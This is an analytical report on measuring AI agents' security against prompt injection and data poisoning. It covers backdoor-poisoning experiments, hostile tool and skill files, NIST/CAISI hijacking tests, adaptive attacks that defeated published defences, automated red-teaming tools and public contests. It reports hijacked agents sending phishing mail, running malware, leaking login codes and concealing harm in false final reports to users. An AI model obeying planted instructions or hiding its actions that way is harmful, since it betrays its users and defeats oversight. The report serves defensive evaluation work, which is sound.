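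Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused harmful requests except when the trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

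The result undermines the idea that size protects a model from poisoning, but it doesn't show that an attacker could poison an office assistant to do something useful to them. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the finding to the much larger models behind leading agents requires extrapolation. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to a thief, and the experiments don't show whether 250 documents could teach a model a more complicated behaviour, such as redirecting payments when it sees a certain phrase. The German backdoor also slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

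A buyer also can't use this test to check a model. Souly and colleagues could test for the backdoor because they had chosen its trigger. The small firm doesn't know whether its assistant's model has a trigger, let alone what it is, and a backdoored model behaves normally in ordinary tests. The experiment is evidence of how easily someone could poison a model, which affects how carefully developers should choose and record their data.

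### Hostile tool descriptions and skill files

Engineers who connect a tool to an agent also give the model a written description of what the tool does and how to call it. In AgentDojo, the agent's prompt includes the documentation for every available tool. A supplier who alters a description can therefore put text in front of the model before the agent opens any email, and the text will appear again in every later session. *MCPTox* is a fixed test of this attack. The "MCP" in its name stands for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Skill-Inject* tests a similar attack through skill files, which users add to teach an agent a procedure, such as how their firm handles expenses.

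These tests need different checks from hostile email tests. A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never calls it, because the description of a calendar tool can influence how the agent uses a payment tool. The tester therefore has to examine everything the agent did, including its use of tools that nobody tampered with.

Skill files are harder still, since they consist of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Developers can train a model to distrust commands in an email, but a model that distrusted every command in a skill file couldn't use the file. If a skill file for the office assistant includes a step that copies each invoice to an outside address, that step could be theft or ordinary bookkeeping, depending on whether the address belongs to the firm's accountant. A useful test has to include harmless steps that look suspicious, or an agent could get a perfect score by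 ignoring its skill files.

A good result on AgentDojo can't replace such tests, because AgentDojo's attacks arrive only in the data that tools return. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four workplaces to find out whether a comparison of models on one attack surface (a place where an attacker can reach the system) still holds on another. Similarly, the assistant's resistance to hostile emails doesn't give the owner of the small firm a reason to accept an update to the payment connector without reading it.

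### NIST's hijacking evaluation

The best-documented fixed test of agents in operation is still the one NIST published in January 2025. The institute within NIST that ran it was then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its main published tests of agent hijacking carry the name CAISI.

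The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding harms that it lacked. In the new scenarios, an attacker tried to make the agent download and run an unknown program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day. NIST found that all three kinds of attack frequently succeeded. Running the original version repeatedly would not have shown this, because a fixed test measures only the harms its designers thought of.

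The team then wrote the new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Measuring success on held-out tasks guarded against attacks that work only on the examples used to develop them.

The team wrote the new attacks for Workspace, but they also worked in the banking, travel and Slack workplaces. NIST concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the system. Keeping the assistant's set-up secret is therefore weak protection for the small firm.

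The tested model had been among the best at resisting hijacking on AgentDojo, and it could still have been the right choice for a buyer. NIST didn't write attacks tailored to competing models, and those models might have done even worse.

NIST also broke down the results by attacker goal. Attempts to steal and delete the user's largest files rarely succeeded but would do great damage. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded and would also do great damage, since the attacker could then launch other attacks from the user's machine. This makes the malicious program the more urgent weakness to fix.

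### What happens when an attacker tries again

AgentDojo normally runs each attack once, while a real attacker can often send another email for free. One attempt per attack isn't enough to measure how much this difference matters.

The strongest old attack had an 11% success rate. It could have had an 11% chance of working in every scenario, or it could have always worked in 11% of the scenarios and never in the rest. Both would give the same success rate on one attempt, but with repeated attempts, the share of scenarios in which the attack worked at least once would rise in the first case and stay at 11% in the second.

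| Attempts per scenario | Same 11% chance everywhere | Certain in 11% of scenarios, impossible elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 11% |
| 25 | 95% | 11% |

The middle column treats every attempt as independent. If the chance of success in a given scenario is the same on every attempt, the true figure must lie between the two columns. After 25 attempts, the range is 11% to 95%, so the true figure can only be found by repeating the attacks.

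For NIST's five attacker goals, the rise in average success rate from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts fits neither extreme. The simplest pattern that would produce both averages is four goals that succeed about 71% of the time on each attempt and one that never succeeds. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth would not, for an average of 80%. The real results were probably less tidy, but this pattern shows why the attempts can't be treated as independent.

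Suppose a tester picks one of these five goals without knowing which kind it is. The chance that the first attempt succeeds is 57%. If the first three attempts all fail, the tester has probably picked the goal that never succeeds, so the chance of success on the fourth attempt falls to about 6%.

A fixed test also leaves out how attempts affect one another. The owner might notice a strange email and block the sender, which would make later attempts harder. An attacker who sees how the assistant replied to the first email can write a better second one. A firm that lets strangers send its assistant unlimited email should plan around the rate over many attempts. The single-attempt rate is more relevant where each attempt is expensive or likely to raise an alarm.

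### DeepSeek and American models

Fixed tests are most useful when several models face the same attacks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

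A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could be 1.2% and 0.1% or 48% and 4%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for one attacker goal. The older R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. This ratio of about nine covers a different DeepSeek model and only one goal, but the gap was large in absolute terms.

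The comparison also had a political purpose. The White House's AI plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the size of the gap depends on the choice of attacks, which is a more serious concern. The same institute had already shown how much new attacks could change one model's score. If American developers had trained their models against the attacks in the test and DeepSeek hadn't, the ratio would overstate the difference that a determined attacker would find.

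Ticong reports that CAISI ran models from local copies rather than through their makers' online services. A company's own service can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks, so results for the copy may not hold for the service. But the downloaded copy is the right version to test for a firm that plans to host a DeepSeek model itself.

The 12-fold figure describes models from 2025, and newer Chinese models may be quite different. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered capability and cost but not hijacking. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered hijacking for a publicly downloadable model from another Chinese company.

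CAISI used a private test called HijackEval, in which the agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The fixed part of the test combines four attacker goals with three routes of entry and draws on 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, goal and route, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. Using the same scenarios for both would have overstated the attack's success, because some of its lead would have been luck.

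None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks aimed at each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other downloadable models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. No one could have predicted that weakness from the public attacks alone. The ranking is provisional because the automated search covered only one goal and one route, with five runs, and CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra safeguards switched on.

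### Why fixed tests age

Once several models resist every attack in a fixed test, the test can no longer rank them. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI describes leading models as "increasingly robust to known static attacks" and counts this among the main difficulties in measuring security.

Some of that robustness may hold only against the attacks tested. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one attack but fails against others. They therefore objected to security benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have since got past defences for which attack success rates of 0% had been reported.

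Developers' models can also do well on a published test without the developers trying to cheat, because the test's text may end up in the training data. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much results can differ between public and private tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included private benchmarks, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. Those tests measured capability, and part of the difference may come from DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report. A public set of attacks can have the same problem, with the added danger that a buyer may treat the score as a promise of safety.

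Agents change too, and a test set written in 2024 could not have fully covered the agents of 2026, which edit large software projects and operate computers through their screens. Most fixed tests also end with the session, which is too early to detect memory poisoning.

Test designers have responded by keeping attacks private or replacing them often. Keeping attacks private slows their leak into training data, but outsiders can't check results from HijackEval as they can those from AgentDojo. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published the software for their test, withheld most of the attacks, offered to run the full set on request, and planned to update it every quarter. Frequent updates make scores harder to compare, since a model that scores 5% on this spring's attacks and another that scores 5% on last autumn's have taken different tests.

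An old test is still worth keeping to check whether an agent has lost protection it used to have. Suppose the small firm runs the same 50 hostile emails against its assistant every time the model changes. If one email succeeded before an update and 12 succeed afterwards, the owner has good reason to go back to the earlier version.

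## Attack tests that adapt to the defence

The small firm can use its 50 saved emails to detect that an update has weakened the assistant, but not to establish that a new filter for hostile messages works. The filter's designers probably looked at similar emails when they built it, and a thief whose email fails will write a different one.

The firm needs to know how often the best attack a thief could find would succeed. A fixed test gives only a minimum for that rate, which further attacks can raise but not lower. The most useful attacks to add are those designed for the specific defence, because the defender has to commit to a design first and the attacker can then study it. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 essay on military codes.

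Research on image recognition went through the same cycle years ago. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recalls that researchers regularly broke defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. The paper, written by a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that tests of language model defences had become worse than those of a decade earlier. Designers were reusing fixed lists of old attacks, or running general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence.

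### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences. Most protect against prompt injection, and the rest protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get help that the developer has forbidden the model to give.

Three of the defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds automatically tuned wording that discourages harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text for signs of an attack. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check, on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know what it contains.

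The attackers also came in four kinds, all of which try an input, observe the result and revise. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help, so they need full access to the model. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. Search attacks keep a pool of past attempts and have a language model vary the promising ones. The fourth kind was human, with more than 500 people taking part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best against each defence, so no defence faced all four.

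Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack most of the rates exceeded 90%. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel was originally reported to miss almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacker evaded it every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence.

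The remaining seven defences can be added to any model, which makes them easier to compare. The researchers ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The table shows results for two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard one included in AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini |
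|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer testing a new filter on that model would have measured a perfect score and could easily have credited the filter. Comparing results with and without the filter would have exposed the mistake, but only an adaptive attack could show whether the filter added any protection.

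Spotlighting added almost no protection on Gemini. The search attack needed a median of 13 tries to succeed against the undefended model and 14 against the defended one. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so it wasn't much of an improvement overall.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on wording make the model no more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results don't fit this conclusion well, since Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on that model from 75% to 47%. Some of the drop may be luck, because the search ran only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs. The researchers predict that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

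As a group, people were better attackers than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favours people because it sets the combined results of a crowd against a single run of the program. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

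### What a convincing test would include

An experiment can never prove a defence secure. As Nasr and colleagues write, it can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. In their attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model got nowhere at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved rapidly from there. Testers with a smaller budget would have stopped too early and confirmed the original claim.

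They therefore ask designers to attack their own defences by hand before publishing, since designers are often best placed to see the weak points. They also ask them to release their code in a form that others can easily attack. Companies should give human testers the full details of any defence. Automated attackers are useful as a minimum standard, but designers shouldn't aim to beat a particular one, because it would then become another fixed test.

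The scoring also needs checking. Automated attackers sometimes raised their score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and AI models that judge whether an attack succeeded can be fooled. The team checked its own successful attacks by hand.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because each was tested with its original procedure and these procedures differ. The researchers also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside material, since the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore provides little evidence about defences that restrict what an agent can do, as opposed to those that try to stop it from being misled.

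### Automated testers in 2026

Contests are expensive to run for every new model, so researchers have built programs that adapt their attacks without human help. These programs have different purposes, and readers can easily misread a program's results if they don't know its purpose.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, which aims to test a new model in few tries by reusing lessons from models it has already attacked. The researchers ran it against nine models, with at most ten tries per case. They used 30 cases from AgentDojo and 21 from IPI Arena, the public version of the test that Dziemian and colleagues built. The attack success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 3% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 93% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Opus figure reflects one success in 30 cases, so chance could have doubled it or reduced it to zero. On IPI Arena, allowing ten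 tries instead of one raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29% to 43%.

A high success rate can come from one trick that works everywhere. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) introduces a tester that measures how many different kinds of attack a model is vulnerable to. It sorts attacks into 34 techniques and counts how many of those techniques succeed at least once. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, AutoPI's broad setting broke 43% of AgentDojo scenarios using 31 techniques. Climbing the Hill, a rival tester trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84% of the scenarios but used only 21 techniques.

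The number of techniques matters because developers train their next model on the attacks that testers find. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added two similar types of attack to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar type then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite a finding from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise hostile instructions in the results of tools, early versions became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in, although tests of tool results alone would have shown an improvement.

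AutoPI had much less success against a newer commercial model, Claude Haiku 5.5. It succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, compared with five each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill and four for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The paper's summary accurately describes AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. More importantly, no adaptive tester succeeded often. Haiku 5.5 is probably harder to hijack than the models of 2025, though a mid-sized open model wrote AutoPI's attacks, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

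Agents that operate a computer through its screen have done worse. In *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive attacker with up to ten tries succeeded in 24% of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4% and 0% for the benchmark's own fixed attack. *SIR* counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished its user's task, so a victim might have noticed nothing wrong. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models' resistance to deception spread over several steps and reports attack success rates of 17% to 32% within three tries.

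Estimates of the resources such testing needs depend on what is counted. Wang and colleagues put the extra cost of preparing PIMiner at about $20 in fees for querying the target models, assuming the user already pays for a subscription to run the attacking side. Damianakis and Psounis counted the computing work on both sides and found that PIMiner needed the most of the testers they compared. Including preparation, it used 14.5 seconds of graphics processor time per try, against 0.6 for AutoPI. The two papers also ran PIMiner on different attacking models. Either figure is small for a well-funded developer. AutoPI made about 305,000 tries against Qwen in roughly 96 processor-hours.

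### What developers publish before release

Developers now report results from their own adaptive tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the results down by setting, number of tries and safeguards, and VentureBeat reports the main figures. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives the main figures for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI's figure comes from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which includes a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Google report how often the model resisted attacks, and the table converts their figures to attack success rates.

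| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
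| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Using tools | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions hidden in outside content | Average for a single query | 0.21% |

A single figure per model would mean little. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but in another, attacks succeeded in more than half the scenarios even with safeguards. A firm choosing a model for its office assistant would need the result for the setting closest to its own use. An assistant that reads email and makes payments is not a coding agent, and it usually doesn't work through a screen.

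Each developer's later models seem to do better on that developer's own tests. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. It also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security testing company.

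### Why the figures don't line up

The table's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra is far ahead. Google's 40% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 150 tries worked, while OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over single queries. That average is compatible with anything from 0.21% of scenarios breaking at least once in 200 tries, if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, to 34%, if they are spread evenly. A buyer therefore can't tell from it how the model would fare against a persistent attacker.

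The Fable 5 figure, as Digital Applied presents it, is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that 0.41% of scenarios broke within 200 tries, or that 0.41% of all tries succeeded, in which case as many as 56% of scenarios might have broken at least once.

Developers also use different attackers, and the choice of attacker can affect results as much as the model does. Damianakis and Psounis gave several testers the same computing budget against the same model on the same scenarios, and success ranged from 43% to 84%. Two developers could therefore publish figures about 40 points apart for equally secure models. OpenAI also uses its attacker, GPT-Red, in training, so a model may do well partly because it has learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks. To guard against this in its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI had half the prompts written by a second attacker that it had not used to create training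 data.

The meaning of "prompt injection" also varies. OpenAI's usage includes direct attacks, in which users try to override the developer's instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, but more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. That higher rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

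Studies also define a successful attack differently. Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. Xiong and colleagues also required the agent to finish the user's task. Most IPI Arena scenarios add a third condition, that the agent conceal the harm from the user. Each extra condition lowers the measured success rate without making the agent safer.

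A common test would remove some of these differences, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use IPI Arena in their reports. However, Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition. Using a fixed set makes the scores easier to compare, but it has the weaknesses of any fixed test.

### Are the attackers in these tests too strong?

The main objection to adaptive tests is that real thieves have far less information and fewer tries. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search program received the filter's confidence that its text was hostile, and it had 800 tries. AutoPI receives the user's exact request and a record of what the agent did after each attempt. A thief writing to the office assistant doesn't know what the owner has asked it to do and may get no feedback unless the money arrives. Damianakis and Psounis accept this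 objection. They add that each failed attempt in the real world risks detection, and they warn readers not to treat their rates as estimates of real-world risk.

The usual reply is that a defender needs an upper bound on how often attacks succeed. If an attacker with every advantage rarely succeeds, one with fewer advantages will succeed even less often, so the defender doesn't have to guess how much a particular attacker knows.

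There is also evidence that these advantages matter less than they seem to. MELON depends on keeping its hidden check secret, but on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The number of tries an attack needs may not protect the firm much either, since half of the successful attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 tries or fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that the software behind many commercial agents is public, so an attacker can build a close copy and practise on it as often as necessary. Xiong and colleagues found that what their program had learned by attacking Claude Opus 4.6 helped it against Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no further learning from failures.

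If an adaptive attack breaks 40% of scenarios, the best possible attacker can break at least 40%, so "upper bound" is too strong a term for the result. Google's general attacker, which could use any technique, broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, but when Google restricted it to a single technique, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique throughout, but evidently didn't. People also succeeded in every scenario where the search program of Nasr and colleagues had failed. The success rate in an adaptive test is probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve but lower than an expert could.

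For the office assistant, these two readings suit different decisions. When the owner sets a limit on payments to new accounts, it is safest to assume that some attack will eventually work, because no published result rules that out. For estimating losses over a year, the success rate for the few tries a typical thief might make is more useful. In the screen tests of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate over 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%, while a single try without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Noticing the first few failed attacks and cutting off the sender could therefore reduce losses more than a better filter would, provided that the thief can't return from a new address.

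## Public competitions to attack agents

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd of people succeeded in every scenario where the search program had failed. In public contests, similar crowds attack many models at once. The organiser builds simulated agents, offers prizes and lets anyone attack them. Gray Swan, the security testing company, has run two very large contests of this kind with government institutes from Britain and the United States.

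### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants won $171,800 in prizes. An automated judge ruled on each attack, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart (later CAISI) heard appeals.

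Participants could attack directly, by writing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data it would read. The table gives average success rates by the kind of violation attempted.

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | None tried |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
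| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap is widest for prohibited actions, which would include paying a thief. Some of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios, since participants didn't attack the same agents with the same goals by both routes. The rates are also far higher than the overall 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), probably because Zou and colleagues divided by the number of user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts.

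Every model broke every rule it was tested on at least once. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, called ART (Agent Red Teaming), and ran it on 19 models. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Because these attacks had already worked, the figures describe an attacker who starts with other people's best attacks.

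### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked

The second contest covered only indirect attacks. Gray Swan held it in late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's systems, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the results by model cover the other 37.

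In the threat model, the attacker controlled one fixed piece of outside content, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a file. The attacker could read the whole conversation up to that point, see which tools the agent had used, and knew the exact harmful action to aim for. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools, and the attacker couldn't follow up within the same conversation.

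The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker tries to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted five stars.

That false report was part of the test. Dziemian and colleagues reasoned that most users read only an agent's final message, because the record of its tool calls is too long and complicated to check. An attack that leaves no trace in the final message can therefore go unnoticed even if the full record is available.

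Two judges checked these conditions. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. The prompt judge was a language model that read the agent's final turn and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. One criterion was always that the agent showed no awareness of the planted instruction. The prompt judge was not given the attacker's text, which made it hard for an attack to hijack the judge.

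In 32 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both the tool judge and the prompt judge. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, so concealment didn't count, and two used only the prompt judge. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A stricter mark would have lowered the measured attack success rate for every model.

Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The published success rates divide successes by all attempts, including unsubmitted ones. This is reasonable if participants submitted every attack that worked, but any successful attack they didn't submit counts as a failure.

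### Success by model and setting

Participants successfully attacked all 13 models. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Rates for the other Claude models and the GPT-5 models were also near the bottom of the range.

The concealment rule accounts for part of this 17-fold gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final message also met the prompt judge's criteria. For Opus 4.5, the second figure was about 24%, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. On harmful actions alone, the gap was about eightfold. The owner of the small firm would care about both figures, because a message disclosing an unexpected payment is much more useful if the bank can still stop the money.

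Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the examples in the models' safety training. If so, the coding rate was low partly because the scenarios were realistic, and more realistic email scenarios might also have produced lower rates.

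The order of the settings doesn't hold for every model. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The paper calls this the only exception, but its figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same pattern, with 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use. An overall average would be a poor guide for a firm choosing between these two kinds of agent.

### Thirteen scenarios or half a percent

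A second measure counts the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The count was 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3.1 also failed in every scenario, but it faced only 29 because it can't process images.

Judged by the number of scenarios broken, Opus 4.5 looks much less secure than its 0.5% attack success rate suggests. As with the developers' own figures, the success rate describes typical attempts, here including clumsy ones by beginners, whereas a scenario counts as broken if even one attempt succeeded.

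Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated. Either the model is weak in only a few places, or participants focused on scenarios where someone had already found a successful attack. The owner of an office assistant would want to know whether the 13 include payments.

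The number of scenarios in which a model failed doesn't separate weak models well once each has faced many attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 19,600 attempts, of which 8.5% succeeded. If that many attempts were spread evenly across the 37 scenarios, a model would probably fail in all of them even if only 1% of attacks succeeded, so the count would be the same at either rate.

Successes against each model rose roughly in step with attempts throughout the contest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) takes this as evidence that more effort always produced more successful attacks. That is true of the totals, but it doesn't show that people kept discovering new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and so counted each lightly edited copy of a working attack as another success.

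Dziemian also warns that a 0.5% rate is a serious risk for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies to attacks written by contestants who knew the agent's task, and most emails are not attacks. The warning is still reasonable for a firm that attackers target repeatedly.

### Attacks that work on other models

An attack transfers if it was developed against one model and also works on another. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two additional ones.

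How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

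Many attacks failed when rerun against the model they had originally beaten, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 therefore worked on some other models about as often as attacks typically do when rerun against their original target.

Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the first contest, where attacks on robust models generalised well to less robust ones and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that contest, reports transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

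Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weak models. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

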